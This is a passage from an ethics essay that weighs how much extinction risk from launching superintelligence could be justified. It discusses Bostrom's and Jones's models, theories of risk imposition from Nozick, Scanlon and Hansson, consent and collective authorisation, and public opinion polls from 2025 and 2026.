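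That is a good reply to the claim that old people have had enough of life, but the prioritarian argument has two other weaknesses. It ranks people by how long they would live without superintelligence, although a child killed by a failed launch would have one of the shortest lives. It also assumes that the worse off would get treatments for ageing. Poor countries waited much longer than rich ones for Covid vaccines, and if the same happened with these treatments, many of the people with the strongest claim to an early launch would die before they could benefit.

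### Wealth or longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked a similar question, starting from economic growth. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. As people become richer, they care less about money and more about staying alive, so at some point they should stop using AI.

How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if well-being has an upper limit, as in many standard economic models, they should stop much sooner. With one common choice of limit, they would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer and having taken a risk of about 4%. If the AI carried a 2% risk of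 extinction each year, they shouldn't use it at all under either assumption.

In his second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. A larger value of γ (gamma) means that extra consumption loses its value faster:

| γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
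| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than one in four. Extra years don't lose value the way extra money does, since they offset the risk of death directly. Jones's model, like Bostrom's, therefore supports accepting a high risk mainly if AI makes people live much longer, not just richer.

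Unlike Bostrom, Jones also counts people born later. If AI only increases wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the highest acceptable risk in his model, because extinction would destroy more. But if AI also halves death rates, the highest acceptable risk rises above 90%, because more people would enjoy longer lives for the rest of time. This result assumes that death rates would never fall without AI. Jones notes that his models leave out safety research and the option of waiting for it to reduce the risk. They also assume that a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people would disagree.

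### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to the people who would never be born if humanity died out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this especially surprising because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. Bostrom deferred that perspective to later work. In a discussion of the paper, he said he would not, all things considered, endorse the person-affecting view, which leaves out people who would never be born, but that it might be part of a more plausible combination of views. He added that governments in practice spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations.

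That is a reasonable defence of studying the view, but not of using it alone to choose a launch date. By the same reasoning, any earlier generation with a small chance of becoming immortal would have been justified in risking humanity's whole future for it. Someone who cares about both people alive today and humanity's survival would probably want a date between the nine years and the 39 in the simplified model, depending on how much weight they give to each.

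### Longer lives without superintelligence

Ordinary medical research, perhaps with help from less powerful AI, might also slow ageing. People could then wait for a safer launch with less risk of dying first. If medicine cut the yearly death rate in the simplified model from 2.5% to 0.25%, the best delay for the average person would rise from about nine years to 30.

Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would justify a longer wait, and that it could do so even before the treatments arrived if people could confidently expect them. But he doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because new treatments need long trials and take time to reach most of the world. He thinks that if death rates changed sharply around the time AGI became possible, they would be more likely to rise than fall, for example because AI had made it easier to produce biological weapons.

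He calculates what would happen if death rates fell, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. His main results therefore assume that nothing except superintelligence will greatly lengthen the lives of people alive today. If that assumption is wrong, delay does less harm than he calculates. Faster medical progress would also save lives without the risk of building superintelligence.

### Who would get the extra years

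The model assumes that everyone who survives a successful launch receives the same long life. If instead a tenth of people lived another 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 176 years. Launching would then increase average life expectancy as long as the risk was below 77%, but it would be against most people's interests, because nine in ten would face that risk and gain nothing.

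Bostrom recognises that citizens of the leading country, or the people who carry out the launch, might gain more than others. He says that how the gains are shared is outside the scope of his paper, which concerns how the launch date affects different people. But his claim that the poor should want an early launch depends on how the gains are shared.

The model also has only two outcomes, a very long life and immediate death. Bostrom points out that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people could accept a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. But people who survived might live under permanent tyranny, or suffer so much that they would rather have died. If such outcomes are likely enough, the highest acceptable risk of a failed launch is lower than he calculates.

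### What people want

Many people care about things that Bostrom's model leaves out. Haggstrom suspects, without survey data, that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He finds the case for rushing ahead abhorrent, even though he is 58 and the model implies that people his age have more reason to hurry than young people do.

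Bostrom replies that what people say they want may differ from what is good for them. They may misunderstand their interests, disagree with him about the risk, or care about someone else. A grandmother might gain from an early launch but prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake. He thinks such concern for others roughly cancels out, because young people who have time to wait also love parents and grandparents who don't.

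That may be true of living relatives, but it doesn't cover future grandchildren or a wish that humanity should continue after one's own death. Someone with that wish could understand the calculation and still turn down a gamble that increased her own life expectancy. Haggstrom also criticises the paper for not discussing consent. When another critic said that the analysis ignored the patient's preferences, Bostrom answered that working out the consequences of a choice can help people make it, whoever should have the final say.

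## When it is permissible to impose a risk on others

One reader of Bostrom's paper objected online that its reasoning would also support mass murder. If it is worth launching superintelligence with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because survivors would live another 1,400 years, then it is also worth killing a random 97% of people to give the other 3% those years. Bostrom's simplest model gives both plans the same score, because each person has a 3% chance of 1,400 more years either way. That averages 42 years, compared with 40 if nobody acts. The reader thought the killing was slightly better, because the survivors could have children and humanity would go on. Since nearly everyone finds the killing horrible, they should find the launch at least as bad.

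Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable, only calculated that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that. He also thought that actively killing people might differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers were identical. He added that the killing would give people equal chances but very unequal outcomes.

His last point depends on the distinction between ex ante complaints, which are based on a person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and ex post complaints, which are based on the harm someone ends up suffering. Neither plan gives the average person an ex ante complaint, since both slightly improve her prospects. But the killing leaves 97% of people with an ex post complaint about a plan that benefited the other 3%, whereas if a launch killed everyone, nobody would have gained at the victims' expense.

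So the two plans differ, but "letting technology progress" makes a launch sound too passive, since somebody has to build the system and switch it on. The objection still succeeds against the idea that people may impose any risk that improves everyone's average prospects.

### Three projects

Philosophers have proposed several other tests. Three invented projects show where they disagree. Each project earns $10 billion and would kill 100 people on average:

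| Project | Who faces the risk | Each person's chance of death | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | A million people | 1 in 10,000 | The same million people, $10,000 each |
| Few winners | A million people | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 of them, $1 million each |
| Outsiders at risk | 1,000 people | 1 in 10 | 10,000 other people, $1 million each |

### Adding up gains and losses

Expected-value reasoning multiplies each possible gain or loss by its probability and adds up the results for everyone. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that value, 100 deaths count as a loss of $1.3 billion, so the gains from all three projects easily outweigh the losses. An economist might give less weight to money that goes to rich people, which would lower the value of the last two projects. But it would still make no difference whether the people who died were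 the ones who gained.

The method works well for decisions that governments make repeatedly. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Luck evens out over so many accidents, so making seat belts compulsory will almost certainly save lives. Luck doesn't even out over a single rare event. Hansson points out that nothing could balance out a nuclear war, however consistently people followed the method elsewhere. The same is true of extinction caused by AI.

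Hansson also describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. The first choice kills 0.9 people on average and the second kills ten, so expected-value reasoning requires the manager to send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Some people would send him anyway, especially if he had taken the job knowing the danger, but the expected-value calculation doesn't account for what he agreed to. Critics quoted in *So severe and close restraint* object that a method which sacrifices some people for the greater benefit of others cannot be justified to everyone it affects.

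### Rights against risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without permission. Killing someone clearly crosses it, but it is less clear whether taking a small chance of killing someone does. If it did, nobody would be allowed to drive, because every driver slightly raises the risk that a stranger will die.

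Nozick saw no principled way to set a threshold below which risks could be ignored. In his tradition, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so there is no minimum for harms that are certain and no obvious reason to have one for harms that are merely possible. He also noticed that many risks, each too small to worry anyone alone, can add up to a frightening total for which no single person is responsible.

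Nozick considered three ways a society could treat a risky activity. It could ban the activity, allow it if those responsible compensate the people they harm, or allow it if they compensate everyone they put at risk. He thought the third option was fairer than simply letting people impose risks on one another, but enormously cumbersome.

The project with shared gains passes a rule that requires compensation for everyone at risk. Officials who value a life at $13 million would price a 1 in 10,000 chance of death at $1,300, and each person receives $10,000. In the project with few winners, the winners could compensate the other 990,000 people at the same price for about $1.3 billion, and each winner would still keep roughly $870,000. That project would fail the test if the winners paid nothing.

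Compensation is much less help to the outsiders. Multiplying $13 million by their 1 in 10 chance of death gives $1.3 million each, but someone who would accept $1,300 for a tiny risk might refuse a 10% risk at any price. A defender of rights would probably ban that project. Nozick thought that even where compensation is possible, it can be unfair, because full compensation only leaves people as well off as they were before, while whoever imposed the risk keeps all the profit from a deal the others never made.

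Nozick's account treats rushing and waiting differently. He thought that neighbours who stop a manufacturer from using a dangerous process do not owe the manufacturer its lost profits. By the same reasoning, the public would owe an AI company nothing for making it slow down. The patients who die while waiting for a cure are a harder case. Nozick held that a person may take almost any risk with her own life, so on his view a dying woman has a right to try an untested drug. But nobody can launch superintelligence only for volunteers, and her right to risk her own life does not include a right to risk other people's lives.

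### What nobody could reasonably reject

Suikkanen summarises the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism as the view that an action is right if people could justify it to one another on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person objects on her own behalf, and the strongest individual objection counts for more than any number of weak ones. For example, curing headaches would not justify letting someone die, however many people had them.

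Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. On the ex ante version of contractualism, the strength of a person's objection is the harm multiplied by its probability. On the ex post version, it is the full harm, even if nobody knows in advance who will suffer it. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes this as a dilemma. The ex post version makes most public policy hard to justify, because almost any road or power station will eventually kill someone, while the ex ante version may recommend the same things as cost-benefit analysis.

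Everyone has reason beforehand to accept the project with shared gains. But about 100 people will die so that others can have $10,000 each, and on the ex post version any one of those deaths is a much stronger objection than someone missing out on the money.

Johann Frick defended the ex ante version in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. If every child received the second vaccine, about 1,000 would die, but a parent thinking only of her own child could reasonably choose it.

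Frick added the condition that when a policy has several stages, those who carry it out must be able to justify each stage at the time. A lottery for deadly medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects before the draw, but afterwards somebody would have to force a particular person into the laboratory, and that person would no longer face only a small chance of harm. The plan to kill a random 97% of people fails for the same reason. A launch that went wrong by accident would involve no such stage, so Frick's condition supports Bostrom's claim that the launch differs from the plan. The condition would not excuse developers who learned that their system was about to kill people and carried on.

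The ex ante version also has an awkward consequence. Suppose one missile will kill a man alone in a field and another will kill 1,000 of a city's ten million residents, and the defenders can stop only one. Each resident faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, while the man faces certain death. On the ex ante version, his complaint is by far the strongest, so the defenders should save him, although most people would save the thousand.

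It also has trouble with the project that has few winners. If we compare people one to one, losing $1 million may seem worse than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, which would favour the project. But a person at risk could still reasonably reject a rule that let the winners keep everything when they could easily afford to pay her. The outsiders could reject their project on either version, because for most people a 10% chance of death is worse than missing out on $1 million.

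Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that theories which don't add up different people's complaints give people in the far future only a weak claim on us to prevent catastrophes. This is because anything we do has only a tiny chance of helping any one of them, even though their lives matter as much as ours. Suppose some research would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by one in two million. On average it would save 50 lives. But each person's complaint about not getting that help would be only a two-millionth as strong as a complaint about death, so on these theories a single person in certain danger today would come first. Curran reaches the same conclusion for ex post complaints, once they are also discounted by the improbability of the disaster.

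This argument does not help a company that believes its next system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, because every living person would have as strong a complaint as the outsiders in the third project.

Contractualists must also consider the people a delay would harm. In the simplified launch model, a nine-year wait lowers the chance of reaching a successful launch by 18 percentage points for someone with ten years left to live and raises it by 19 for someone with 60. The older person's complaint against waiting is therefore almost as large as the younger person's complaint against not waiting. The younger person can add that a failed launch would take 60 ordinary years from her and only ten from the older person. The older person can answer that she will get no other chance. Contractualism gives a reason to take both complaints seriously but offers no agreed way to choose between them.

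### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a presumption that nobody may expose another person to risk, and asks what can override it. Letting the risk go ahead whenever somebody benefits more than the exposed person loses would permit exploitation. Requiring that the exposed person herself benefit more than she loses would be too strict. A stranger's driving does nothing for her, so she could veto it, and all traffic would stop.

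People can justify the risks they impose on one another by trading them. One person lets others drive near her, and they let her drive near them. The risks needn't be of the same kind. Someone may live beside a factory whose products only others use, while using the products of a factory that pollutes someone else's neighbourhood. But if these trades only had to leave everyone better off, a society could give all the dangerous jobs to one class, whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore concludes that a person's exposure to risk must be part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

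The project with shared gains passes, and the one with few winners could pass if other projects benefited the people it left out. If the town ran 100 such projects and a different 10,000 people won each time, everyone would receive $1 million for a total risk of about 1%. If the same people won every time, the rest would have good reason to object. The outsiders' project fails unless they receive something very large in return, and a few of those 1 in 10 risks would kill many of them before their turn to benefit came.

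Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death. Nozick objected that children who die from those risks never get to impose any themselves. People whose countries would receive AI treatments decades late are in a similar position.

Hansson's test also leaves much to judgement. He doesn't say how large a fair share is, and he describes the rule as a preliminary proposal. An AI company could argue that its risks belong to a fair system because people everywhere benefit from cheap AI. A critic could reply that this benefit is too small to justify a risk of extinction. An exchange of risks also depends on people who bear a risk now getting their turn to benefit later, and extinction would end the exchange for everyone at once.

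*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. The head of an AI company has all three roles. A patient hoping for a cure is exposed and may benefit. Someone who would receive none of the gains is only exposed, and she has the strongest complaint. Sharing the gains with her would give her a benefit, but she would still have no part in the decision.

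### What compensation can do

Compensation works best for losses that leave the victim alive. A worker who loses her job to AI can receive an income, training or a share of the profits. If she reliably gets enough, she has much less reason to complain.

Philosophers disagree about why society should compensate the victims of useful but risky practices. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante version of contractualism can't explain this duty. On that version, a person has no complaint about a practice that was in her interest beforehand, whatever happens to her afterwards. But most people think an injured pedestrian deserves help even if she was right to want roads. This is a reason to count complaints about the harm that results as well as complaints about the risk beforehand, as Suikkanen proposes.

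Nozick defines full compensation as leaving someone no worse off than she would otherwise have been, which no payment can do for a dead person. He suggested a partial solution. If the law required a payment to the estate of anyone killed, a person could sell the right to that payment to a company that bought many such rights, and get some money while she was alive to enjoy it.

The scheme fails for extinction because no company would survive to collect, so nobody would buy the rights. Liability insurance would be equally useless. People could only be compensated through a benefit they receive before the risk is taken. If a life is valued at $13 million, fair compensation for a 1% risk of death is $130,000. Paying that to eight billion people would take about $1 quadrillion, or nearly nine years of the world's output. People in poor countries would probably accept less, but only because they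 have less money, which is a bad reason to pay them less for the risk to their lives.

In Bostrom's argument, a successful launch would in effect compensate people for the risk with much longer lives. That is more fitting compensation than money, but people would receive it only if the launch succeeded, and a failed launch would kill everyone who needed compensation for it.

### The taxi and the Faust parameter

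In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi ride with two close relatives. A drawbridge begins to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death means losing about five months of life on average, so the jump isn't worth it even in terms of expected value.

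Häggström compares this with the decision by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to release GPT-5, which was not yet out when he wrote. He sees three differences: nobody can reliably estimate the risk from AI, the stakes are far higher, and the taxi driver at least asked his passengers. He thinks all three call for more restraint from Altman. The first and third do, but higher stakes can also justify taking more risk. A passenger on the way to life-saving surgery might tell the driver to jump, and advanced AI might offer centuries of life instead of five minutes.

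In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson corrected readers who had taken this for a forecast. He gave a separate estimate, also about 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. By September 2026 he was far more alarmed, and wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that he himself had been wrong. If a person's forecast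 rises like this while their Faust parameter stays the same, they may no longer consider AI worth the risk.

A Faust parameter describes how one person would gamble. Aaronson's curiosity may be worth a 2% risk to him, but a farmer who doesn't care about quantum gravity would bear the same risk. Häggström says only that his own parameter is far below the present risk, which he puts at 10% or more. He calculates that a one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, but he doesn't treat that as decisive, because philosophers disagree about how to handle tiny chances of enormous harm.

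In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, considers the fear that the first nuclear test in 1945 might ignite the atmosphere. He says he could have accepted the test because calculations had ruled out the disaster beyond reasonable doubt, but that even a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably have been too high. Häggström is less reassured by the calculations, since the physicists' report called for more work. Saunders would allow a significant risk to others only with overwhelming evidence, checked by independent reviewers, that the benefits outweigh the harms. He says that benefits estimated at 1.1 times the harms wouldn't be enough, because the estimates could easily be wrong, but that ten times might be.

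Even a risk that seems acceptable once may be unacceptable if people keep taking it. Häggström warns that if 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new model from OpenAI's rivals. If each release carries a fresh risk p, the chance of surviving n releases is (1 − p)^n:

| Number of releases | Chance of survival at 2% each | Chance of survival at 0.1% each |
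|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
| 34 | 50% | 97% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |

If three companies each released a new model every four months, they would together release 34 in less than four years, and faster progress could shorten that time.

The calculation assumes that every release carries a separate and equal risk. But a small update to a model that has proved safe may add almost no risk, while the first system able to escape human control could account for most of it. Developers also learn from each release. They can't be sure which release will be the dangerous one, though, and Saunders expects them to gamble each time that they haven't reached it.

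Someone willing to accept a 2% risk from advanced AI as a whole would need to divide it among all the releases. With 34 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. Rival companies would also have to share the 2%. If five companies each allowed themselves 2%, the total risk would be almost 10%, although each could claim to have stayed within the limit.

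## Whether people without a voice can be said to accept the risk

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent. Operating on a competent adult who has refused is wrong, and usually illegal, even if the operation would save her life. Anyone who relies on the comparison therefore has to explain who could consent on humanity's behalf.

### Individual consent

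In medicine, consent counts only if the doctor has explained the risks and alternatives, the patient understands them, and she is free to refuse. Parents decide for young children but have to act in the child's interest. In an emergency, doctors may treat an unconscious patient without asking, because she can't answer, waiting could kill her, and she would probably agree. Most of the people whom AI puts at risk can answer, so the exception doesn't apply to them, though a defender of speed might call the daily death toll a similar emergency.

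Häggström borrows Hansson's dilemma about extending informed consent to large engineering projects. If everyone has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead. Even one refusal per million people would mean more than 8,000 worldwide. If people don't have a veto, some face the risk without having agreed to it. Hansson thinks it inappropriate to call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström considers geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, perhaps the closest parallel in the literature, since nobody could opt out of that either.

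Giving everyone a veto might also rule out every option. If a healthy person could veto a launch and a dying person could veto a delay, neither would be permissible.

### Collective authorisation

The usual solution is collective authorisation, in which a fair public procedure approves a risky project without giving any individual a veto. A town can't fluoridate the water of only the residents who agree, so residents vote or leave the decision to an elected council. Similarly, American rules allow some studies of emergency treatments on patients who can't consent, but researchers must first consult the community and publish their plans.

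Häggström thinks AI companies need this kind of consent. He asks for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it, and wrote in 2025 that neither condition was met. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests that people should at least expect consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

A majority can also approve something unjust. If everyone affected by the project that puts outsiders at risk voted in their own interest, the 10,000 people who gain would outvote the 1,000 in danger. This problem matters less for extinction, which would kill the majority too, than for lost jobs or for treatments that reach some countries decades late. For those harms, a fair procedure would also need limits on what a majority may do to a minority.

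### Who should have a vote

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that this is circular. Who is affected depends on the outcome of the vote, which depends on who votes, so nobody could list the eligible voters until the votes had been counted. For example, if a country voted to launch a system that might kill everyone, the decision would affect the whole world, whereas a vote to keep an existing ban might leave life abroad unchanged.

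Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible result could affect. He accepted that this would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Since that is hardly practical, he also discussed alternatives, such as limiting what countries may do to outsiders or making them pay for the harm, though payment would not help people killed by a failed launch.

Critics reply that being affected doesn't always entitle someone to a vote. In one of Nozick's examples, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Other critics would give votes only to people who have to obey a decision, so a farmer in Kenya, who isn't bound by American AI law, would get no vote on it.

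These are good objections to the general principle, but they are weaker against its use here. The suitors have no right to marry the woman, whereas the farmer has a claim against strangers who might kill her. A launch that killed her would also take away more of her freedom than any law she has to obey.

Even a country that held a perfectly fair vote would leave out most of the people at risk:

| If this group decided | Approximate share of people alive |
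|---|---|
| Everyone who voted for the winner of the 2024 US presidential election | 1% |
| All US citizens old enough to vote | 3% |
| Everyone in the United States and China | 21% |
| Every adult in the world | 70% |

A vote of every adult in the world would still exclude about 2.4 billion children, which could change the result. In the simplified launch model, an earlier launch suits people with fewer years left to live. If everyone voted only to maximise their own chance of living to see a successful launch, an electorate without children would choose an earlier date than the whole population would. Many parents would vote with their children in mind, which would reduce the bias. In the 1980s, the demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving parents extra votes to cast on their children's behalf.

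Future people can't vote. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner who speaks for future generations, but the commissioner can only advise public bodies. Future people would have a stake in the AI transition even if it killed nobody. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* describes Teslo's argument that permanently transferring authority to AI could prevent later generations from shaping their own choices.

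### Who decides now

A few company leaders, their investors and a few governments decide how fast to develop AI. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, and two founders together control a majority at Google's parent company. An independent trust can appoint most of Anthropic's board, but the public doesn't elect the trustees.

In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let people across much of the world elect representatives to a governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why the people who were got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig's opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes the remark and says AI companies went on to release their systems without anyone's permission.

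The people who make these decisions may also be more willing to take risks than those who live with the results. Leaders of AI companies have put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 10% to 25%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), but have continued developing AI.

Governments could speak for people outside the companies, but the most powerful ones are competing too. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, quoted by the University of Queensland (2026), thinks competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down, while the public suffers most of the harm and can do little about it.

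### What people say

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults for the poll between 24 and 28 September 2026. Republicans were less worried than Democrats, but 54% of Republicans also said AI was developing too fast.

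In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same share, 63%. Another 19% said the pace was about right, and only 2% said AI was advancing too slowly. The remaining 16% weren't sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers. This difference suggests that many people who are satisfied with the pace, or want it to be faster, don't hold that view firmly.

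Answers depend more on the wording when pollsters ask what should be done. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 86% of American adults would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Given four options for what American companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. In the same poll, 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% did the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

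CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters by a group that campaigns for regulation, found that 82% thought companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show that people can control it. Respondents were asked only whether they agreed, and people tend to say yes to questions of that kind.

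American opinion is also a poor guide to the world's. People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited about AI, and those in Europe and North America more nervous. People worldwide might therefore vote for a faster pace than American polls suggest. But online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are richer and better educated than most of the population, so these surveys may miss the people with the least protection.

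### How much risk people would accept

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a survey that directly asked 933 Australians how much danger they would tolerate, which can't be inferred from the view that AI is moving too fast. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

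Concern for their own survival can't easily explain this answer. By Bostrom's simplest formula, someone with 40 years left who cared only about living longer should accept any risk below 33% to gain another 20 years. The people who refused may care about humanity's future, doubt that the benefits would arrive, object to gambling with everyone's lives at any odds, or simply have reacted to the word "catastrophic".

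In the same survey, 80% would support a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it reduced the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would accept even a 50-year delay. At today's death rate, about 7% of people alive now would die in ten years. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the delay would slightly reduce the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch, from 95% to about 92%, but greatly improve humanity's chance of survival. Some supporters may accept that trade, but the question as Noetel reports it mentions only the reduction in risk, so others may not have thought about the people who would die waiting.

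In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident statistics with the benefits of various activities and estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Critics objected that people may tolerate a danger only because they don't know about it or can't avoid it, so the statistics don't show which risks people would agree to.

Official limits for involuntary risks are low. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for a member of the public. A 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would be about 1 in 7,400 a year, which is over that limit. The expert forecasters Noetel cites put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%.

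No government has set a comparable limit for AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that, without a level of risk accepted by society, AI developers have been able to use the language of safety engineering to describe speculative thresholds that nobody can verify.

### What a poll can authorise

A poll is better evidence that people have not consented to a risk than that they have. If most patients at a hospital said they didn't want an experimental operation, the surgeon couldn't claim that they had silently agreed to it. But if most said they liked the idea, the surgeon would still have to explain the risks to each patient and ask for permission. The polls are therefore good evidence against the claim that the public supports developing AI at full speed, but majority support would not by itself have authorised it.

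Respondents can also support policies that are hard to combine. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. At least as many supported regulating it like ordinary software, which companies can usually release without anyone's approval. At least a quarter of respondents must have supported both. Lawmakers would have to choose between these policies, but a poll doesn't require respondents to.

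Polls also don't show how much people care. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Those who expect extinction but put other issues first may feel that they can do nothing about it, or may not believe it the way they believe their rent is due. Opinions also change. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%.

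In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI and commissioned the Bryson Gillette poll, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also had "strong public buy-in". AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates and public figures from both the left and the right.

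Under the second condition, even a superintelligence that scientists considered safe would need the public's approval. But the statement doesn't define strong buy-in or specify which public has to give it. It could mean 51% of Americans in a poll or two thirds of the world in a referendum, and a company could choose the easier test. Superintelligence would have failed either test when the statement appeared, at least in the US. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 64% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that developers should first confirm they could make it safe and controllable. Only 16% were content with normal business development or wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

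### Whether people have already agreed

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to the creation of superintelligence, though some defenders of the companies say that people consent to AI by using it. Many people also use AI because their employers expect it. Even among daily users, only 39% supported unrestricted development in the Bryson Gillette poll.

Refusing to use AI also doesn't protect anyone from the risk. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 about the claim that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Someone who avoids AI can't leave at all, because a catastrophe would kill her too.

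Elected governments have a better claim to speak for the public. Voters don't approve each weapon or power station, and leaders can legitimately make unpopular decisions. Democracies with nuclear weapons already expose their citizens, and everyone else, to a risk of catastrophe without a referendum.

But this reply works only if a government made the decision. American AI companies mostly set their own pace, and Congress has passed none of its main proposals to regulate frontier AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, so many of them could not have expressed their view by voting. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres featured prominently in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections, which suggests that AI is becoming an ordinary political issue. But a candidate's position on a local data centre is little evidence of how much risk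 of extinction her voters will accept. And even a democratic American government has no mandate from people in other countries.

### Whether the public knows enough

AI companies would still need people's permission even if, as another reply claims, ordinary people know too little to judge. Few people can explain how a model works, but few patients can explain how an anaesthetic works either. If a patient doesn't understand an operation, the doctor has to explain it better and can't treat the patient's ignorance as permission. The duty to explain is harder to meet if companies keep the relevant facts secret, as Anthropic did with most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

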